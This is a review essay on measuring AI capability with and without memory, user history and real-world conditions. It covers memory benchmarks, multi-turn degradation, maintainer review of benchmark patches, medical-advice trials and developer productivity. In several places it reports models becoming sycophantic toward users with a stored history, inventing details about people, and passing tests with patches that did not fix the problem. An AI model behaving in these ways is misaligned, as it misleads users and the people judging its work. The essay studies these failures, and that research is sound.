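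In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory, and had it update its lessons after each one. With the finished lessons, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. This overstates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model got right, and it would likely fail some on a second try even without the lessons. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better estimate. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

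The experience itself was sound. GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 puzzles when it condensed all the solutions in one pass. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with raw records of earlier episodes. Three systems that turned such records into lessons succeeded 58% to 79% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

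| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its lessons after every puzzle | 43.2 |
| Could only add lessons | 50.0 |
| Could add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Could only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records | 76.6 |

Their figures suggest that rewriting did less harm than old lessons distorting new ones, although they call rewriting the most damaging step. Hiding the earlier lessons added 20 points, while forbidding edits added only 7. The model also merged puzzles that needed different methods and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In WebShop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate. Ding and colleagues similarly warn that a summary can drop the exact date or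 identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

Stronger models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models run as coding agents with full control over their own memory, and tested them on puzzles as the memory grew:

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
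| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

With memory, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished about ten points below their scores without it, GLM 5.2 finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above. Part of each model's decline from its best score is probably chance, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually followed by a lower one. But chance does not explain why two of the models finished below their scores without memory.

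### Longer series and newer models

These results seem to favour keeping the full history, but *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that full history loses its advantage over a long series of questions, because the text that holds what the system has learned also makes every later question more expensive. The study tested a system on a longer series of questions about a Formula 1 database. It did not rerun Mem0 or ACE, so it is evidence that full history becomes expensive, but it does not show that the alternatives would do better.

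A long history can also mix up unrelated work. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) compared one shared history with a method that sends each task to a separate memory, using Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. The average gain over the stateless version was between −0.03 and 0.04 with one shared history, between 0.16 and 0.31 with separate histories, and between 0.21 and 0.38 with the full method. For Opus 5, the gain rose from −0.03 with a shared history to 0.27 with the full method. Recent models can therefore benefit substantially from memory, but an evaluator who tried only the simplest design would have found almost no benefit.

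There is much less evidence about long deployments. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their series are shorter than many real uses. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Its assignments build on one another, and its 19 simulated applications preserve the effects of earlier actions. It reports that learning from experience remains a key challenge for current agents. None of these tests follows a system through weeks of real work, in which colleagues change their minds and other people edit the files.

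### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Another way to test memory is to make later sessions impossible to complete without it. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with MemoryArena, a set of more than 700 tasks in shopping, group travel, web search, mathematics and physics. In one task, an agent buys a camera body in the first session and has to choose a compatible lens in the next. Each task takes 57 actions on average.

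GPT-5.1-mini completed only 16% of tasks with its full history, 12–15% with four dedicated memory systems, and 17–23% with four retrieval systems. These figures weight the five subject areas equally. None of the systems completed any group travel tasks.

Retrieval helped most in web search, where the record of a single session could exceed 120,000 tokens. GPT-5.1-mini completed 6% of the searches with its full history and 28% with a simple keyword search over past sessions. He et al. write that external memory also helped consistently with mathematics and physics, but their results support this for only some of the retrieval systems. On mathematics, the dedicated memory systems averaged 18%, compared with 26% for full history.

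MemoryArena's main results include no run without memory, so they show which kinds of memory work better but not how much memory adds. An agent without memory would presumably do very badly because it would not know which camera it had bought, so the gain from memory would be large but unsurprising.

MemoryCode, an older test, shows how much the comparison matters. Its 360 simulated histories, described in *From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025), each follow a mentor training a new programmer over 1 to 100 sessions. Among much irrelevant talk, the mentor gives simple rules, such as starting every function name with "g_", and later changes some of them. The model must then write code that follows the current rules.

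GPT-4o followed about 90% of the rules when it saw each one alone, but only 30% when it had to find them in histories of more than 15 sessions. Rakotonirina and colleagues present this as a severe failure, and it is one as a test of memory. But the rules are arbitrary, and a model that had not seen them followed fewer than 1%, so even this poor memory was a large improvement over starting afresh.

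One model, Command R+, still did badly on long lists when it was given only the rules and their updates, without the irrelevant talk. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out which version of a rule was current. Searching for the relevant sessions did not help either. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but outdated information still causes trouble in the newer tests.

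A system could complete each task in STATE-Bench without memory, but memory might make it more reliable by recording which procedure worked. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping, in which an agent must follow a company's procedures while talking to a simulated customer. Each task runs five times. Without memory, GPT-5.1 completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and it succeeded in all five runs on only about 30% of the travel tasks.

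So far the measured benefit is small. Microsoft (2026) reports an improvement of about 5% on STATE-Bench and τ-bench when its agents could store procedures. It does not say whether this means five percentage points or 5% of the earlier score. Microsoft sells the memory system it tested.

### Which component produced the gain

Comparing results with and without memory shows that something in the saved material made a difference, but not what. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four steps: keeping a record, finding it again, using it, and doing better as a result. The agent in the epidemiology task saved its notes and found them again but didn't use them. Its final score would have been just as low if it had never saved them.

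In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to trace these steps. Their benchmark has 204 sessions in 26 scenarios. It clears the context window between sessions, so later sessions can improve only through what the agent has stored. They ran every test session with and without access to the stored material, keeping the model, prompt and tools the same.

Seven models all scored higher with memory in an agent framework called Hermes, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.51 to 0.75. The models gained most from remembering facts and replacing outdated ones, and usually much less from reusing procedures. When Xue and colleagues kept the model fixed and compared four existing frameworks, the effect of memory ranged from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.13, so whether memory helps or hurts a model can depend on the software that manages it.

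Two of those frameworks, Hermes and nanobot, both gained 0.13. Hermes improved on all four kinds of task, while nanobot improved mainly where it had to replace old information and did worse at reusing procedures. The logs also contained less evidence that nanobot had saved the right material and read it later. Xue and colleagues caution that even a good log does not prove that a stored note caused a success. They suggest deleting or corrupting the note and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

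The gain from memory can also rise because the system got worse without it, so choosing a system by gain alone can mean choosing the worse one. Xue and colleagues added a rule that made Hermes consult its memory before certain actions. The gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17 even though the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, because the score without memory fell further.

Chance affects the baseline as well. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory (Codex was mostly an exception) but only once without. In poker, GPT-5.4's winnings without memory ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds across the five set-ups that used the model. Differences between the scaffolds may explain some of that range, but a lucky or unlucky baseline run would change the measured gain from memory as much as a better memory would. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), which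 uses the same six tasks, reduces this problem by averaging five runs without memory and comparing every method with that average.

### What this means for isolated scores

The radio task is the best example for critics of isolated testing. Without memory, all 12 systems averaged 0.22, because a system that sees one scan can do little more than report the transmitters active in it. With memory, their scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. An isolated test would have rated these systems as equal, even though some scored more than twice as high as others on the full task.

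However, the isolated test left out only the system's skill at building up an accurate picture over many scans, not its skill at reading a single scan. Whether 0.22 understates the system's capability depends on which skill the score is meant to represent. It clearly does for someone who wants a radio band monitored for months.

In other cases, a score from testing without memory may be too high. The memories that Zhang and colleagues studied helped early on and did harm only later, so a system that keeps condensing its notes could end up doing worse than one that starts afresh. A test at release could miss this.

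Evaluators who add memory to a test also have to design that memory well. With one shared history, Opus 5 would appear to gain nothing from experience, which would understate its capability just as testing without tools can. Finding no benefit is informative only if there was something to learn from the tasks and the evaluator tried more than one memory design.

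## Whether a shared history with a user raises capability

Tests of memory mostly measure what a system gains from its own earlier tasks. Some users believe that the exchange with a person matters more. They say that certain abilities appear only in long conversation with a user who treats the model as a collaborator rather than a tool. Some add that pasting in a prompt can't reproduce the effect, because it develops through the exchange itself. If they are right, isolated tests would miss these abilities no matter how many tools and tokens the evaluator supplied.

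### What the claim's supporters report

The boldest claim that a shared history raises capability is in *Emergence Thresholds in Persistent LLM Interactions*, a post by Riddick on the forum LessWrong. Riddick, a former audit manager for the state of California, used ChatGPT over 743 days and about two million words to prepare for a court dispute over an estate. Riddick reports that the system developed strategic reasoning, adaptive learning and a sense of its user's intentions that neither rival models nor new sessions could match.

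The main evidence is the verdicts of nine other AI systems. For example, Llama 4 gave a score of 85 out of 100, and Microsoft Copilot wrote, "This isn't just a spark. It's a flame." Riddick calls these judges independent, but two of them were newer versions of ChatGPT, and Riddick had described the emergent behaviour to Copilot before it designed its test. None of the verdicts is based on a comparison of success rates on tasks with known answers.

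Riddick also explains that the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so Riddick pasted the relevant documents, decisions and history into each new prompt. Every session therefore started fresh with a long prompt, and anyone who gave the same text to another copy of the model should have got much the same results. That leaves two ordinary explanations for the improvement: the prompts held a lot of information about the case, and Riddick had two years to get better at writing them.

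In *The Emergence of Relational Intelligence Without Consciousness (RIWC)*, TD (2025), a professor and conductor, shares a memo that GPT-4o wrote about their months of conversation. In the memo's examples, the model recalled TD's preferred wording of the folk song "Shenandoah", changed its tone as TD's confidence about reviving a choir rose and fell, and began to write "we" without being asked. TD concedes that this is one user's case and not a repeatable experiment. Recalling the song's wording shows that the product's memory worked, and the other examples concern the model's manner. None of the examples shows the model failing at a task and later succeeding at it.

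Such reports are a reason to run a test, but they cannot separate three effects of a long exchange. The system gets information about the user and the task, the user learns how to direct the work, and the two may settle into a friendly tone. Only the friendly tone is specific to the relational claim, since an evaluator could supply the information in a document and a skilled user could bring the skill to a new session.

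### Information about the user and the task

Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested how much better models' advice gets when they have facts about the user. They wrote 30 requests for advice, such as one from somebody who wants to train for a marathon, and 10 profiles of invented people. When five models had facts from the profiles, a judge model rated their answers as more useful in every case, by 0.20 to 0.75 on a five-point scale. The models also gave harmful advice less often.

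The facts also led the models to invent more information. The share of answers containing inventions rose from at most 1% without the facts to between 3.7% and 11.7% with them, and the models mentioned fewer of the important things that they still did not know. They seem to have treated partial information about the person as complete. Litvak and Liu reduced the share of answers with inventions to between 1.7% and 4.0% by adding a list of the kinds of personal information that might be missing.

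Which part of a history the model sees also matters. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages with parts of the history removed. A judge model compared the answers. Deleting the whole history made answers much worse. But replacing each of the chatbot's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. More than a third of the users' messages needed no history.

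The model's earlier replies sometimes made its later ones worse. In one conversation, the user asked for a different method of analysing data, and the model carried over a setting from its earlier code that did not belong in the new method. If the benefit of history had come from a developing relationship, shortening each of the model's past replies to one line would presumably have hurt its performance more. These were ordinary chats, though, and a collaboration that lasts months might depend on more of its past.

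A user's history can lead a model to answer factual questions wrongly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, describe models that answer correctly without a history but, when given one, give a wrong answer that fits what the user said earlier. Counting these cases shows only the losses, because it leaves out questions that the history helped with. In a fairer comparison, they simulated teaching by having small models play learners and question larger models, the teachers, about facts the learners had got wrong. Learners scored 10.5% lower on average when their teachers had access to a user's history. The teachers had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may not carry over to the best current systems.

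Part of the problem is that systems select memories poorly. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that irrelevant memories interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants. Their remedy, which makes the model reason about which memories apply, resolved 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant.

### When answers differ without improving

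Some of the evidence that people cite for the importance of history measures only whether answers change. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had 800 users put 13 prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini, but nine of the prompts asked for recommendations of things like films, restaurants and haircuts, which have no correct answer. A restaurant in the user's own town is a better suggestion than one a thousand miles away, but a measure of variety scores both the same if other users did not get them.

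The other four prompts came from benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues chose questions on which the stateless answers already varied. On one of the two medical questions, different users received all four possible answers. Only one is right, so at least some of the extra variety was error. The users' histories may not explain all of the extra variety, because a chat product can add instructions that a direct request to the model lacks.

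Wang and colleagues have better support for their warning about rankings. In their runs with simulated users, MMLU scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. A small lead in isolated tests may therefore disappear once the models are personalized, but this variation doesn't show that personalized systems know more.

*Context Curves Behavior* goes further and proposes a score for a model's use of its history. In this preprint, *Context Curves Behavior* (2026), seven models answered questions about philosophy, and six of them also answered questions about medicine. Each model answered with the true history of the conversation, with the same history in scrambled order, and with none. The score rests on the similarity between two texts, which a program calculates by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists:

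ΔRCI = RCI(true history) − RCI(no history)

Here RCI is the average similarity between the question and the answer. A positive ΔRCI means that answers stay closer to the question when the model has the history, not that they are right. A reply that merely restated the shop's complaint about double tax charges could be more similar to the question than a correct repair would be. In the preprint's data, the tested version of Claude Opus had a slightly negative ΔRCI in philosophy but the most consistently high ratings for insight.

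For most models, the medical scores were strongly positive and the philosophy scores were near zero. The preprint attributes this contrast largely to a change of method, because the medical trials compared answers with one another instead of with the questions. The results are still evidence that some models respond to the order of a conversation as well as its contents. The scrambled history is a good control, and a study that scored answers for correctness could reuse it.

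### The user's skill at directing the work

The user also learns from a long exchange. After some months, the shop's developer knows which details the system needs and when to start over. The clearest evidence that these choices matter comes from experiments that hold the information constant and vary only how the user delivers it.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. One instruction was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces than when they came all at once. GPT-4.1's score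 on writing database queries fell from 93% to 46%.

When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop in the split conversations. In those conversations, models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then built on their own mistakes.

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, which let them separate a model's best performance from its consistency. They defined

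aptitude = P₉₀

unreliability = P₉₀ − P₁₀

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on the same instruction. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. On a good run, then, the models could still do most of the tasks, but users could depend on them much less.

A user can recover part of the loss by restating every requirement at the end of the conversation. When a simulated user did this, GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when the original instruction was given in one message. An experienced user might therefore put everything a long conversation has established into one complete request and start a new session. That would raise performance by ending the shared history, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that continuing it brings out hidden abilities.

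The test is harsher than most real conversations because its simulated user reveals at most one piece of information per message. But in a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, even splitting an instruction into two pieces still made results less reliable.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, while the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the loss persists when models can look up documents, and that the search method that did best with complete questions lost the most.

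Li and colleagues then tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. The average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Replacing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. A shared history can therefore contain both useful work and errors that make the model's later answers worse.

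Training can reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method in which models train themselves to handle split instructions. On mathematics, the method closed 75% to 100% of the gap while leaving performance on complete instructions largely intact. A model trained this way would depend less on its user's skill.

These experiments show that the way a user delivers information can change a score by tens of points. When a system seems to improve over two years of use, some of the improvement may therefore come from the user making better requests. None of the experiments compares skilled with unskilled people, which would require trials of people working with AI.

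### Tone and rapport

Most research on tone changes a few words in front of a question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It scored 80.8% when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. The gap nearly disappeared when they repeated the test in February 2026 for a follow-up paper, with scores of 82.2% and 82.6% (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026).

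The follow-up also put 570 MMLU questions to four inexpensive models in seven tones. The flattering version told the model that it was the smartest the user had ever known, and the threatening one promised to destroy it if it got the question wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the tones:

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
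| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

The largest statistically significant gain over neutral wording was 1.3 points, from threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash. The losses were much larger, at about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when flattered and about 11 for GPT-5-nano when threatened. Tone can clearly lower some small models' scores, but these results give little evidence that kindness brings out a hidden ability. Each tone was tested with only a few phrasings, so particular words may have caused some of the effects.

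A supporter of the relational claim could fairly object that one line of flattery is very different from months of collaboration. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the claim because they also varied the earlier conversation. Five models answered 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish after a polite history, an impolite one or none. Polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11%, though courteous or direct prompts did best in English and assertive ones did best in Spanish.

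Mehta and colleagues rated answers on qualities such as clarity, depth, readability and toxicity, but not on correctness. A model that gives polite users longer, warmer replies could score higher on several of these qualities without solving any more problems. The results are therefore better evidence that a user's tone affects a model's style than that it affects its ability.

### How personalization makes systems more agreeable

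Models are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and a shared history with the user can make this worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and measured how often the models failed to mention any wrongdoing by the user.

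A profile summarising the student's conversations raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the effect may have little to do with knowing the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after invented conversations that belonged to none of the students.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *PersistBench*. Stored memories led the typical model among 18 to give overly agreeable answers to 97% of one set of questions and bring up irrelevant personal facts on 53% of another. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these are not everyday rates.

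Litvak and Liu found, by contrast, that facts about the person made all five models less sycophantic, with the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 7.3% to 1.3%. Different definitions of sycophancy probably explain much of the disagreement. Litvak and Liu counted an answer as sycophantic if it supported the user's plan without raising some critical missing fact, so a model that already knew about a user's heart condition, for example, could more easily pass. Jain and colleagues tested whether a model would tell users that they were in the wrong, and a profile of someone's interests and opinions doesn't help with that.

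The supporters' evidence is harder to trust because a system that agrees more readily with a user will probably seem more perceptive to that user, whether or not it has become better at anything. Long-term users are therefore poor judges of their own system's progress, and other chatbots are no better if they have just read the user's enthusiastic account.

### An experiment that could settle the question

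The controlled evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large gain from rapport, but none of these studies tested a long, friendly history on tasks with objective scores. Such a test is feasible because, in most products, the model receives whatever is kept of its history with a user as text, which researchers can copy and edit.

Take a set of programming faults like the shop's, with hidden tests that decide whether each repair works. Before every attempt, the model receives a history of the same length. The final request is identical, word for word, so the user's skill at writing it cannot vary. Only the history changes:

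| History | Useful facts about the code | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral work on another project | No | No |
| Friendly work on another project | No | Yes |
| Neutral work on the shop's code | Yes | No |
| Friendly work on the shop's code | Yes | Yes |
| The friendly shop history, in scrambled order | Yes | Yes |
| Another developer's friendly history with the shop's code | Yes | Yes |

An editor would create the neutral histories by removing the warmth from the friendly ones, and a second person would check that every fact remained. Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did, would be simpler but would remove facts as well as warmth.

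Write S(i, f) for the success rate, where i is 1 if the history contains useful information and f is 1 if it is friendly. The first four conditions give three results:

effect of information = ½ [S(1,0) − S(0,0) + S(1,1) − S(0,1)]

effect of rapport = ½ [S(0,1) − S(0,0) + S(1,1) − S(1,0)]

interaction = [S(1,1) − S(1,0)] − [S(0,1) − S(0,0)]

Suppose the four success rates, in the order of the table, are 40%, 41%, 60% and 61%. Information adds 20 points and rapport adds 1. A user who compared the first day with the last would see a rise from 40% to 61% and might attribute all of it to the relationship. If the fourth rate were 75% instead, rapport would add 15 points when the model also had the information and only 1 when it did not. That 14-point interaction would strongly support the relational claim.

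The last two conditions test whether the history has to be shared. If the scrambled history works as well as the original, how the exchange developed over time doesn't matter. If another developer's history works as well, a well-informed colleague's notes are enough, even if they don't come from this particular person. To cover the user's skill, a further comparison would give a fresh session a one-page brief written by the developer. If the brief worked as well as months of conversation, an evaluator could capture the whole benefit without any relationship.

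The experiment would have to be large. With success rates near 50%, researchers would need roughly 390 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions, and about 4,400 per condition for a 3-point difference. Using the same faults in every condition would reduce both numbers. The researchers should also repeat the test on several models, because the models in the studies of tone behaved so differently from one another.

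Supporters might reply that an edited transcript is not a relationship, since the user can no longer respond to what the model does. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own replays. A second stage could address this by randomly assigning people to work with the same system for some weeks in either a warm or a businesslike manner, then giving every pair the same new faults to repair. Supporters could also offer their own transcripts for the first stage. Riddick's would suit it well, because the model's only history was the text Riddick pasted into each session.

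## Where isolated tests overstate what systems can do

A system in use usually has more help than in an isolated test, but it also meets more obstacles. To turn the shop's double tax charge into a benchmark task, an evaluator would describe the fault accurately, check that it can be fixed and write tests that recognise a fix. At the shop, the system might have to start from an email that says only "you overcharged me" and outdated notes from last month. Its fix might pass every test and still annoy the developer, who has to maintain the code. If an isolated test removes more obstacles than aids, its score will overstate how well the system performs in use.

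### Tasks with a clear goal

Automatic scoring requires a clear goal and a result that software can check, but real software work often starts with neither. OpenAI points out that people wrote the issues in open-source projects for one another, often during long exchanges, so the description, the final code and the tests do not always match. A test may reject a good repair because it lacks a detail the description never mentioned, which makes the score too low. Benchmark designers can rewrite the description or discard the task, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether a system can work out what an unclear request means, which is part of a programmer's job.

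Developers also train models most heavily on work that software can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, which is easiest when a program can detect success. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to verify. Automatically scored benchmarks may therefore sample the work that models do best.

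METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes results on tasks that depend more on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

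Results from real work are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents perform on its own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

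Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that benchmarks imply are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and nobody measured them directly.

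The choice of an 80% success rate also makes the ratio larger. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, yet the same agents finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. So success on real tasks seems to fall quite slowly as they get longer. Many failures probably come from problems that can affect a task of any length, such as an unclear request or a missing permission. Naam's evidence more strongly supports the claim that benchmarks overstate reliability than the claim that the agents cannot do hours of work.

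### Repairs that maintainers would reject

In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed code change, or patch. SWE-bench Verified counts any patch that passes the tests as a success, without maintainer review. To measure the difference, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests.

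Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

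Some of the rejected patches solved the problem but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, and the tests had missed this. In those cases a system got credit for a repair it had not made, so its benchmark score could overstate its ability to repair faults under the same conditions.

The comparison disadvantages the models, because each had a single attempt, while most human developers revise their work after feedback. METR does not claim the models were incapable of passing review, and expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project might have required.

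The size of the gap for current models is unclear. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference is not statistically significant when METR includes only models that led the field at release. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, writes that AI repairs to one open-source library went from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. That is one maintainer's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that half of today's passing patches would still fail review.

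### Answers that the model has seen before

Contamination can also inflate scores, and Dan and colleagues considered it hard to rule out on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Memorised repairs would not help a model with the shop's private code. Adding tools or a larger budget to the test doesn't stop memorisation from inflating the score. Evaluators can compare scores on old tasks with scores on tasks written after the model's training ended, but the new tasks may be harder or easier, so it is difficult to measure how much of the score comes from memorisation.

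### Medical advice with and without a patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people assess medical scenarios with a model's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

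Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The conversations show where the difference arose:

| Relevant condition named (% of cases) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
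| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

On average, the score fell by about 26 points during the conversation and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants had left out important information in their first message. Only 7 of the 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not much better than the models at picking out the right ones.

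The control group had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming conditions compared with participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3% of cases, so even without users they did much worse on that question than at naming conditions.

The models had human help even when they were tested alone. Doctors wrote the complete case description that each model received, so they had already decided what was worth mentioning. A real patient has to decide that without help. Laban and colleagues found that models also score lower when information is split over several messages, which may explain some of the loss.

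Simulated users did not reproduce the problem. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A test with a simulated user may therefore still produce a score that is too high.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were acting out a written case for £2.25, so they had less reason to take care than someone who was really ill. The study is strong evidence that a high score for a model tested alone did not guarantee good results when the public used it, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the gap between the two today.

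### Developers working with AI

Experts can also perform worse with AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

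That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimate that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

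The true speed-up was probably larger than measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The tasks and people that gained most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

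People's own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the first trial measured a slowdown in the spring of 2025, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group. The survey asked about value and the trial measured speed, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

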